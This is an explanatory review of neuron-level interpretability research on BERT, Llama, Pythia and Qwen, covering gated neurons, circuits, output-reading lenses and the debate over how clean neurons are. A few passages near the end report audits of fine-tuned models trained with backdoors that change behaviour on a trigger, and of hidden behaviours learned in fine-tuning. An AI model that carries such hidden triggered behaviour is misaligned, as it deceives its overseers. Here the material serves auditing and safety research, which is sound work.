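| −6 | 3 | −0.01 | −0.04 | Almost nothing |

When the gate value is well above zero, the gate is open and the activation has the same sign as the up value. When the gate value is far below zero, the gate is closed. When it is weakly negative, SiLU is slightly negative, so the activation has the opposite sign to the up value. SiLU never falls below −0.28, but the up value has no limit, so a gate value of −1 and an up value of −20 give an activation of 5.4. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which these weakly negative gate values matter, so treating SiLU as ReLU isn't always safe.

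A BERT neuron has only one input value, and its activation function, GELU, never falls below −0.17. An input of 3 multiplies the neuron's output vector by 3.00, while an input of −3 multiplies it by −0.004. In practice, a BERT neuron therefore only adds its output vector, whereas a Llama neuron can also subtract it.

Researchers can miss neurons that distinguish two languages if they rank neurons by the difference in average activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 12 on half of all French tokens, −12 on the other half, and 0 on English tokens. Its average activation is zero in both languages, so this ranking would miss it.

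We also can't tell from the sign of the activation alone whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a word, because that depends on the output vector v too. If we reverse the signs of both w_up and v, every activation changes sign but the neuron adds exactly the same vector as before.

The gate can also act as a condition. In an example from Gerstner and Schütze, the gate detects that a verb is likely to come next, while the up weights and the output vector both represent the word "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens "review" if the hidden state already points toward that word, and pushes the hidden state further away if it points away from it. In many real neurons, the gate and up weights are nearly perpendicular but still seem to represent the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking.

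In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) encountered the sign problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where one neuron promoted its token at positive values and another at negative values. He multiplied each neuron's up weights by the model's final matrix to see which tokens they resembled, which took less than ten seconds for all 458,752 neurons. He found a neuron for "dog" in layer 26 and one for "California" in the last layer, then fixed each of these two neurons at values from −500 to 500. High positive values of the "dog" neuron raised the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" to over 0.9, and strongly negative values lowered it to zero. For the "California" neuron, a strongly negative value made "California" almost certain after "I live in".

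Davies calls this curious, but the weights suggest an explanation. In Llama's last layers, a neuron's output vector often points away from its up weights. If the "California" neuron is like this, a negative value multiplied by a vector pointing away from "California" pushes the model toward it. Davies read only the input side of the neuron, which can't show this. (Values in the hundreds are also probably far outside the normal range, so the test shows what the neuron can do and not what it usually does.)

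### The turn to sparse autoencoders

By 2023, many researchers no longer considered single neurons a promising unit of analysis. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* called individual neurons' lack of interpretability a "serious roadblock" and proposed learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have many more features than the model has neurons, so in principle each concept can have its own feature.

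Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, trace the move to the observations that individual neurons fire on unrelated inputs, that representations seem to change from layer to layer, and that recalling a fact seems to involve many neurons. The first observation has held up. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from it, and explains neurons in three open models better by describing several separate patterns for each neuron than by giving a single description.

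SAEs also have drawbacks. They reconstruct activations imperfectly, so part of what the model computes is left in an error term that nobody can interpret. Each model needs its own SAEs, which have to be retrained if the model changes. The broader goal of breaking models down completely has also become somewhat less of a priority, even at Anthropic, where *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift toward work with nearer-term uses in safety.

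### A small circuit for verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues asked whether neurons really do worse than SAE features as parts of a circuit, a small set of components that can produce a behavior by itself. The main test was subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

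Let m be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. To test a circuit, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that all of them are at their averages. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with no neurons and 3.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, a measure they call completeness. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

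Ablating neurons one at a time would be slow, so the researchers estimated each neuron's importance from pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject. If a is the neuron's activation on the original sentence and a′ its activation on the other one, the score is

(a − a′) × (slope of m in a)

They compared two ways of computing the slope. Integrated gradients, which was used to search for knowledge neurons in BERT, averages the slope over several points between a′ and a. RelP computes it once, in a simplified copy of the model. For each sentence, the copy treats the attention weights, the normalization factors and the curved part of SiLU as constants, so it is almost linear.

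The product inside a gated neuron is the exception. With the curved part fixed at s, the activation is s · g · u, which is about 11.8 when s = 0.98, g = 4 and u = 3. Multiplying each input by its slope would credit 11.8 to the gate value g and another 11.8 to the up value u, twice the actual total. RelP therefore halves the credit at every such product. Otherwise, the credit would double each time a path went through another MLP.

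About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits of SAE features were about as small. Neurons had come out slightly behind SAE features when integrated gradients were used to find them, so their poor reputation came partly from that method. It also came from earlier comparisons that used coordinates of the MLP's output instead of neurons. Circuits made of those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. The results were similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

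That factor of 100 is good evidence for neurons as a unit, and would be expected if the nonlinear function makes them a privileged basis. It is weaker evidence on whether the MLP matters more than attention, because the ablations in a neuron circuit leave the attention heads running and the formula subtracts whatever the model can do without its MLP neurons' specific activations. The sentences follow four simple templates, so a circuit for agreement in ordinary text could be much larger.

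For some neurons in the agreement circuit, both positive and negative activations are meaningful. One neuron in layer 30 has positive activations on the English pronoun "it" and negative ones on several Russian nouns and pronouns, such as the word for "person". All these words are singular, so the sign seems to distinguish language more than number. Someone who looked only at positive activations would take this neuron for an English neuron.

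### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then asked the instruction-tuned version of the model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. An Anthropic study had used transcoders to trace these steps in a Claude model, and Arora and colleagues wanted to see whether they could also trace them in Llama's own neurons.

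The search kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 that were active on every dataset and at many positions. Of the remaining 257, the researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

Multiplying a group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". When the "Texas" group was suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state, as expected if the group's two neurons carry the intermediate step.

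One neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. Changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". That is a large effect for one neuron in a model with almost half a million. Removing a single context neuron from the largest Pythia model, which is about the same size, raised the loss by only 0.2%. But the two experiments measure different things, since a neuron can be decisive for one type of question and barely affect predictions on average.

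The steering results support the account of these 23 neurons. They don't show that the other 234 are as easy to understand, because the researchers chose the 23 based on their descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Addition problems showed that the automatic descriptions can also miss part of what a neuron does. For each digit, the researchers found neurons whose contribution to the answer almost perfectly separated sums ending in that digit from all other sums. This is unlikely to be chance, because they found nothing comparable for remainders after division by 3 or 7, which have no special role in decimal numbers. One neuron contributed almost only when the sum ended in 7, but its automatic description was about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about history and US presidents. Someone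 reading that description would not expect the neuron to help with arithmetic. If the neuron promotes numbers that end in 7, that would explain both its description and its role in addition.

However, a neuron's contribution depends on the answer as well as on its activation. Even a neuron that was always active and always promoted numbers ending in 7 would contribute mainly when the answer ended in 7. These scores are therefore better evidence of what the neurons write than of when they fire.

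### Reading output vectors with the J-lens

Shone and Dunlap, who work at Anthropic, made this distinction the center of their analysis. Multiplying an output vector v directly by the model's final matrix U, as Geva and colleagues had done, assumes that v reaches the end of the model unchanged. For a neuron in a middle layer, however, later layers respond to v and add vectors of their own. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, accounts for the average effect of these later layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts a model is about to put into words. For each layer, it measures how the final vector changes in response to a small change in the residual stream and averages this over many token positions. The result is a matrix J, and the token scores are then

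scores = U · J · v

For example, if the stream has two dimensions, v = (1, 0), and the final matrix scores "John" by the second coordinate, the direct method gives "John" a score of 0. If later layers typically add 0.8 units to the second coordinate for each unit of the first, then J · v = (1, 0.8) and the score is 0.8, so the neuron promotes "John" only through its effect on later layers.

The J-lens shows that one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is the same in both contexts, but its inputs make it look clearly polysemantic, since computer security and the New Testament have little in common. The automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

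The neuron also shows why the sign of the activation matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it subtracts its output vector, and the reversed vector promotes "John". A researcher who applied the lens to the output vector and assumed a positive activation would have wrongly concluded that the neuron suppresses "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is much lower than the literature on polysemantic neurons would suggest, but it doesn't count neurons that promote one concept with positive activations and an unrelated one with negative activations, since they never do both at the same time. The figure is also somewhat hard to reconcile with evidence that the weights of a typical Llama neuron combine several directions with different meanings. They could both be true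 if only one of those directions makes a difference in any given context.

The result also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions add a lot of noise to the average behind the J-lens. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. A noisy lens could hide a second concept or add a false one, so the 1% figure could be too high or too low.

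### Outputs across layers and facts across neurons

Shone and Dunlap tested whether a direction keeps its meaning across layers, so that one meaning "John" in layer 28 would also mean "John" in layer 15. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This may be because Llama adds each output to a running sum that every later layer takes as input, so a stable code lets later layers use the results of earlier ones. The shared code also lets researchers compare neurons from different layers directly, which is difficult with SAEs when each layer has a separately trained dictionary.

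Facts seem to depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change a large number of them before the model got a fact wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea from BERT that a handful of knowledge neurons express each fact. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, much as the Dallas circuit includes neurons for Texas and for capitals. This is partly expected, because a neuron that affects the answer "Austin" is likely to promote "Austin" or related words. Still, it weakens the inference that facts spread across many neurons are unreadable, which was one of the reasons for turning to SAEs.

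### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

If neurons are readable, they should be useful without further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this on open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons without labeled examples, using the passages that activate them most, their automatic descriptions and the J-lens readings of their outputs.

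The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons are more useful when a researcher has no labels or doesn't know in advance what to look for. They helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that models had learned through fine-tuning.

For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that certain contexts activate, and a researcher can add the same vector in any context. The gap between the two results is consistent with the "John" neuron, whose output is much clearer than its input. Such a neuron would work well for making a model say "John" but poorly for detecting texts about the Gospels.

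Davies found that 75.4% of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, including the "dog" neuron, had the same top token before and after instruction tuning. Labels from a base model are therefore a reasonable starting point for its chat version, which is the kind most people use, though about a quarter of them need checking.

Experiments on programming languages show what can go wrong when researchers select units by activation alone. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, first used a standard method that looks for units active mostly on one language. (They count units in attention sublayers as well as MLP neurons.) When they switched off the supposed JavaScript units in Llama-3.1-8B, its success rate on JavaScript problems rose from 40.9% to 47.1%. Switching off the Python units hurt JavaScript far more than Python. They then ranked units by

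average of |activation| × |slope of the loss|

which is high only if a unit is active and the model's predictions are sensitive to it. Switching off the units selected this way sharply lowered performance on the intended language and had little effect on the others.

### What remains of polysemanticity

The "John" neuron is still polysemantic, because several kinds of input activate it, but its single effect on the output makes it understandable. Researchers who looked only at the inputs mistook it for an incoherent neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) makes a similar case for Qwen.

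Researchers can learn a lot from a neuron's output vector if they want to predict the effect of switching the neuron off. But they can't use the "John" neuron to find out whether the model has recognized a text as religious, because the neuron's two contexts share the next word rather than a property of the text so far. Output readings are therefore most informative about neurons that help choose words, and less so about neurons that analyze the input.

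The compound-word neurons in Pythia are a harder case, because only the sum of several neurons identified "social security" reliably. Each neuron adds the same direction for every phrase that activates it, so its output vector alone can't indicate which phrase was present. That information is in the combination of neurons, so reading them one at a time will miss it even if every output vector has a clear meaning.

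Interpreting a neuron's output as single tokens also works less well for rarer concepts. When Davies searched for a "Dumbledore" neuron, he found a more general one for "wizard". Fixing its activation at a high value made the model generate text about wizards but not about Dumbledore. Sherlock Holmes did have his own neuron. The model can produce Dumbledore's name, so it must do so through some combination of neurons that this method doesn't reveal.

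Finally, the small circuits explain a few specific choices, such as "have" over "has", rather than everything the model does at a token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep active on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. An OLMo model with 7 billion parameters needed about 105,000, and a Granite model with 8 billion needed about 170,000. Both are close to Llama-3.1-8B in size. Many of these neurons may have clear outputs, but there are too many for a person to understand a prediction by reading them all.

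## Single neurons in Qwen and the dispute over how clean they are

The Llama studies explained selected neurons and a few small circuits. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models are understandable as they are, so researchers can study a model without first training a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata based this much broader claim partly on Alibaba's Qwen models.

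### One main job per pole

Cammarata treats the two signs of a neuron's activation separately and calls each one a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles would not yet be understood.

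Counting positive and negative poles separately makes sense for a gated neuron, which can either add or subtract its output vector, but counting whole neurons would give a lower figure. For example, a neuron with positive activations on English pronouns and negative ones on chemical formulas has two unrelated jobs, even though each pole has only one. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job per pole, and many of those could have a different job for each pole.

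The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job is partly a matter of judgment. Cammarata acknowledges this. He kept the percentages mainly because early reviewers wanted a rough number, and he calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata cares more about why several things share a neuron. He thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization rather than from superposition. In recursive generalization, a neuron first detects one thing and then extends to related things during training. The finished neuron looks arbitrary, even though each step makes sense. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

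Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which researchers found the best-known polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, which he blames on problems with the architecture and weak tools. He reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a network with newer architectural improvements and the same size and training data. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things.

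This is good evidence against superposition in that network, but language models have to recognize far more names and phrases. In Pythia, one early-layer neuron responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which is hard to explain as a response to one phrase that spread to a related one.

Researchers also risk explaining neurons in hindsight. The most famous InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article. With enough effort, people can find a link between almost any two things, and annotators of BERT found patterns in random directions about as often as in single dimensions. Predicting the neuron's activations on new text is a better test of an explanation.

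### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata had started a project to do this at OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages together with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 uses only the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token.
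3. The researchers score the description by how closely the guesses match the real activations.

They did this for all 307,200 neurons. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* that about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8. The 1.7% figure that Cammarata contrasts with his new estimate comes from a looser threshold. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 neurons had descriptions that captured over half of the variance in their activations.

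This criterion is much stricter than requiring a neuron to respond mainly to one thing. For example, in a sample of 1,000 tokens, a Titanic neuron might have an activation of 10 on ten mentions of the Titanic, 3 on 200 tokens about other voyages, and 0 elsewhere. Given a description that mentions only the Titanic, GPT-4 would guess 10 on the first group and 0 on everything else. The correlation between the guesses and the real activations would be 0.61, so the guesses would capture 0.38 of the variance (the correlation squared). The neuron would fail the 2023 test, although all its strong activations have the same cause.

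The tools for explaining neurons have also improved. In its summary of the project, OpenAI reports that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did, but that scores rose when a larger model wrote the explanations or when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. Some neurons that seemed uninterpretable in 2023 were therefore probably badly explained.

However, better explainers can't account for everything, because people also struggled to interpret neurons. Cammarata cites a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The choice of model probably matters too. OpenAI found that training models with different activation functions improved the scores, and Qwen has gated neurons while GPT-2 doesn't.

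Even 1.7% may be too high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL's neurons were active on all texts about the concept in their description and on no others, and whether they causally affected how the model handled that concept. Even for the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in, error rates were high and the neurons had little or no causal effect.

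The two estimates differ in model, explainer, unit and criterion, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't mean that neurons are about 50 times as interpretable as researchers thought in 2023.

### What the companion study measured

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

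They first tested how much the model relies on weak activations. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. An average loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, which would lower the typical probability of the right next token by about 6%. Weak activations therefore matter little for average predictions on ordinary text.

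But an average can hide serious damage to particular abilities. If all of the increase in this example fell on 1% of the tokens, the probability of the right token would fall by a factor of about 330 in those places. The test also measures only how many neurons the model needs, not whether a person can understand them.

The 92.2% also excludes the shared expert, a small MLP that processes every token, which the researchers left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. When all active neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%. This correction is modest, and most activations can still be dropped with little effect on the model.

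Tigges and colleagues next looked at how many roles a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The grouping depends first on the neuron's role in the computation and only second on how similar the texts are, so passages on unrelated topics can belong to the same mode. That is reasonable for understanding what the model does, but it's a looser standard than many readers would expect from the claim that a neuron has one role. The researchers also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

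They then had AI agents run experiments on the neurons and describe them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy for a specific neuron. Even the description "ships" would probably do well for a Titanic neuron, because few random passages are about ships.

The accuracy would also mean much less in a search for rare cases. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. The judge would correctly select 95 passages and wrongly select 4,995, so only about 2% of its selections would be right.

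Simulation is a harder test because it requires a value for every token. The researchers ablated a neuron, replaced its activations with values simulated from the description, and measured how much of the damage this undid. If L is the loss, the score is

recovery = (L with the neuron ablated − L with simulated activations) / (largest reduction in L that could be restored)

The result was 73%, measured against the most that could be restored rather than the total damage from ablation. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that is restorable, recovering 73% lowers the loss by 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. The figure also applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, so this range matters most, but the score doesn't measure how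 well the descriptions predict the activations in between. It also doesn't show what would happen if simulated values replaced all of the model's neurons at once, because small errors in one layer would change the input to the next.

New text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because a description that only summarized the top examples might not lead to stronger ones. Together, these tests are much better evidence than the audits in Cammarata's essay because the descriptions could have failed them.

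### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity result came from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every token goes through the same MLP in each layer. This time, the test capped the rise in loss at 2.9%.

| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
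|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs about 20 times as many.

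Part of the increase may come from the way the limit is set. A 2.9% limit allows the loss to rise by 0.087 if it starts at 3, but only by 0.058 if it starts at 2. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the limit is slightly stricter for them, although this probably can't explain a 20-fold difference.

These numbers are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because 286,000 neurons could each be easy to understand. But they give reason to doubt that sparsity will make a large model's predictions easy to follow. Even if every description were perfect, explaining one token would require reading far more neuron descriptions in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest.

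In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron's strongest activations often fall on just a few distinct tokens, which makes the neuron look very specific. But a neuron in an expert only processes the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If an expert received mostly computer code, a neuron that responded to brackets could look specific to code because it never received brackets from other text.

In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai regrouped the same tokens with k-means, which puts similar vectors together, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's groups. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens before measuring the neurons.

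It isn't clear whether this applies to the model Goodfire tested. inneratom-ai hasn't run the check on that model yet, and notes that the model's choice of expert depends much less on the token. Routing also can't explain Cammarata's 90%, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model with no router. inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to test the 90% claim and has asked people at Goodfire to point out any mistakes.

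### Combinations of neurons and unusual text

Other researchers doubted that readable neurons would change much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes three of them on the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

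Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, since labeling each neuron falls far short of explaining how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Responding to critics and supporters, Cammarata accepted that some people had taken his claims too far and that the work is not a full solution. He also said it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter, which is a significant concession because understanding a model's behavior depends on how its neurons work together.

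Connections between neurons may be harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. If one neuron has the output vector v and a later one has the input weights w, the strength of the direct connection between them is w · v. For example, if v is (1, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 0.6, which suggests that the first neuron helps to activate the second. But if the two are never active on the same text, the connection does nothing useful. Such accidental connections are hard to avoid because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons.

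Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, define interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. They studied these weights between learned features in a one-layer transformer and argue that the weights can obscure a computation even when every unit is interpretable. They also disagree with Cammarata about neurons, which they describe as polysemantic.

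Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between these two, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors also points out that a Goodfire method for splitting up a model's weights found fewer active components in the MLP than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, single neurons could be clean while their connections remain difficult to read. The compound-word neurons in Pythia are evidence against this view, at least for early layers.

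Tigges and colleagues deal with part of this problem by tracing how neurons influence each other in particular contexts, rather than reading circuits from the weights alone. But their findings depend on the text they used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* by testingthewaters (2026) accepts that the work is careful but makes this its main objection, arguing that interpretability should help people explain and anticipate behavior they haven't seen before. A simple standard would be whether an explanation is more informative than reading the prompt.

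testingthewaters suggests tests on several kinds of unusual input. In one, the model would see observations from a randomly generated process and have to predict the next one, which it could only do by learning the pattern from the prompt. Others would use nonsense text, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and glitch tokens, which are tokens that make a model behave strangely. These are good suggestions. A neuron that has one job on web text may have another on a kind of input that almost never appears there, and such a case would barely affect average loss or accuracy against random text.

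Manipulating a single neuron can easily make a model behave strangely, but that doesn't answer this objection. *Neuron Persona Library* tested each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons by adding or subtracting its output vector while the model answered "Who are you?" In 3.9% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. The added or subtracted vector started at 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream, and was made smaller only if the reply was incoherent. The experiment therefore shows what an output vector can do at an extreme strength, but not what causes unusual behavior in normal use.

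The best evidence that neurons can help in auditing rare behavior comes from Shone and Dunlap's audits of fine-tuned models. Some of these models had backdoors, which means they were trained to behave differently when a certain trigger appears. The researchers could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the model before fine-tuning, but an auditor can't do this for behavior that a model learned during its original training.

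## What carrying a BERT finding over to Llama requires

The main studies of BERT, Pythia, Llama and Qwen differ in much more than which model they examine. The table compares seven of them, counting closely related studies as one.

| Study | Model | Training objective | Unit | Method | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT | Masked words | Attention head | Compare attention weights with annotated grammar | None for the grammatical heads |
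| Durrani and colleagues | BERT | Masked words | Hidden-state dimension | Linear probe | Remove dimensions from the probe's input only |
| Dai and colleagues | BERT | Masked words | MLP neuron | Attribute the answer to neurons | Zero, double or edit neurons |
| Geva and colleagues | Wikipedia model, GPT-2 | Next token | MLP neuron | Read top texts and output vectors | Fix ten activations in GPT-2 |
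| Gurnee and colleagues (2023) | Pythia | Next token | MLP neuron | Sparse probe | Zero single neurons |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | Next token | Gated MLP neuron | Attribute the answer to neurons | Set neurons to their averages or rescale them |
| Cammarata; Tigges and colleagues | Qwen | Next token | Gated MLP neuron, each sign separately | Describe neurons | Replace activations with simulated ones |

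No two rows in the table differ in only one column, so if a BERT result and a Llama result disagree, the reason could be the training objective, the unit measured, the method or a combination of these. Of the three BERT studies, only the one by Dai and colleagues measured MLP neurons, so it is the natural starting point for a comparison with neurons in Llama.

### What could carry over

A claim that a BERT finding holds for Llama can be about a particular neuron, a neuron with the same function, a pattern across many neurons, or a method. For example, Niu and colleagues used Dai's search to find a neuron in BERT, number 1094 in the tenth layer, that makes plural determiners such as "those" more likely.

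No particular neuron carries over between separately trained models, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their input weights and output vectors, changes only the order in which the MLP adds the same terms, so the model computes the same function. Neuron 1094 in Llama's tenth layer therefore has no special relationship to neuron 1094 in BERT's tenth layer.

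A neuron with the same function could still exist under another number. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured how common such matches are under the best conditions. They used five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, meaning different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer's neurons, and computed

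excess correlation = average over the four models of (best match among neurons − best match after rotation)

If a neuron's correlations with its best matches average 0.8, and those with its best matches after rotation average 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. A neuron counted as universal if this value was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

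So even with the same architecture and data, most neurons have no close match in another model. BERT and Llama differ in architecture, data and training objective, so a randomly chosen BERT neuron probably has no single counterpart in Llama. But the proportion of neurons with a close match understates how many functions two models share. The 0.5 cutoff for a match is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and a function performed by one neuron in one model and by three in another would count as missing.

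A neuron that detects plurals is more likely to carry over, because the universal neurons included some for plurals, negation and verb forms. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, reports that ablating universal neurons significantly raises the loss, and that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages of training.

Patterns across many neurons can carry over even when individual neurons don't match. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with the vectors the final matrix uses to score tokens. Some neurons strongly promote a small set of tokens, such as years, and others strongly suppress such a set. Promoting neurons became more common from about the middle of GPT-2 Medium, and suppressing neurons outnumbered them at the very end. The pattern was nearly identical in all five models and largely the same in Pythia models with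 up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different types of grammatical agreement share hidden-state dimensions in English, Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, the more similar two languages were in structure, the more dimensions they shared for subject-verb agreement.

The method is the easiest part of a BERT finding to carry over to Llama, but carrying it over shows the least about Llama. Dai's search, for example, returns a few neurons whatever model it is run on.

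### Differences that can break a transfer

To compare how widely BERT and Llama spread grammatical information, researchers have to measure the same unit in both, because results for hidden-state dimensions don't predict results for individual neurons. In Llama, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons to account for the choice of verb, so a change of unit alone could look like a huge difference between models.

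The gate in Llama's MLP makes a neuron harder to compare with one in BERT. When the gate value g is well above zero, the activation is close to g times the up value u, and

g · u = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²) / 4

For g = 4 and u = 3, this gives (49 − 1)/4 = 12, and for g = 4 and u = −3, (1 − 49)/4 = −12. So a large positive activation means the input lies far along the sum of the neuron's two weight vectors, and a large negative one means it lies far along the gate weights minus the up weights. Piotrowski therefore treats the two signs as separate features, each with its own input direction. A comparison with BERT should do the same, which doubles the number of units in Llama-3.1-8B from 458,752 to 917,504. Searching more units makes a good match by chance more likely, so the random baseline has to search just as many.

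Researchers can check whether the gate in Llama's MLPs causes a difference from BERT by running the same test on GPT-2 or Pythia, which are decoders with ungated MLPs.

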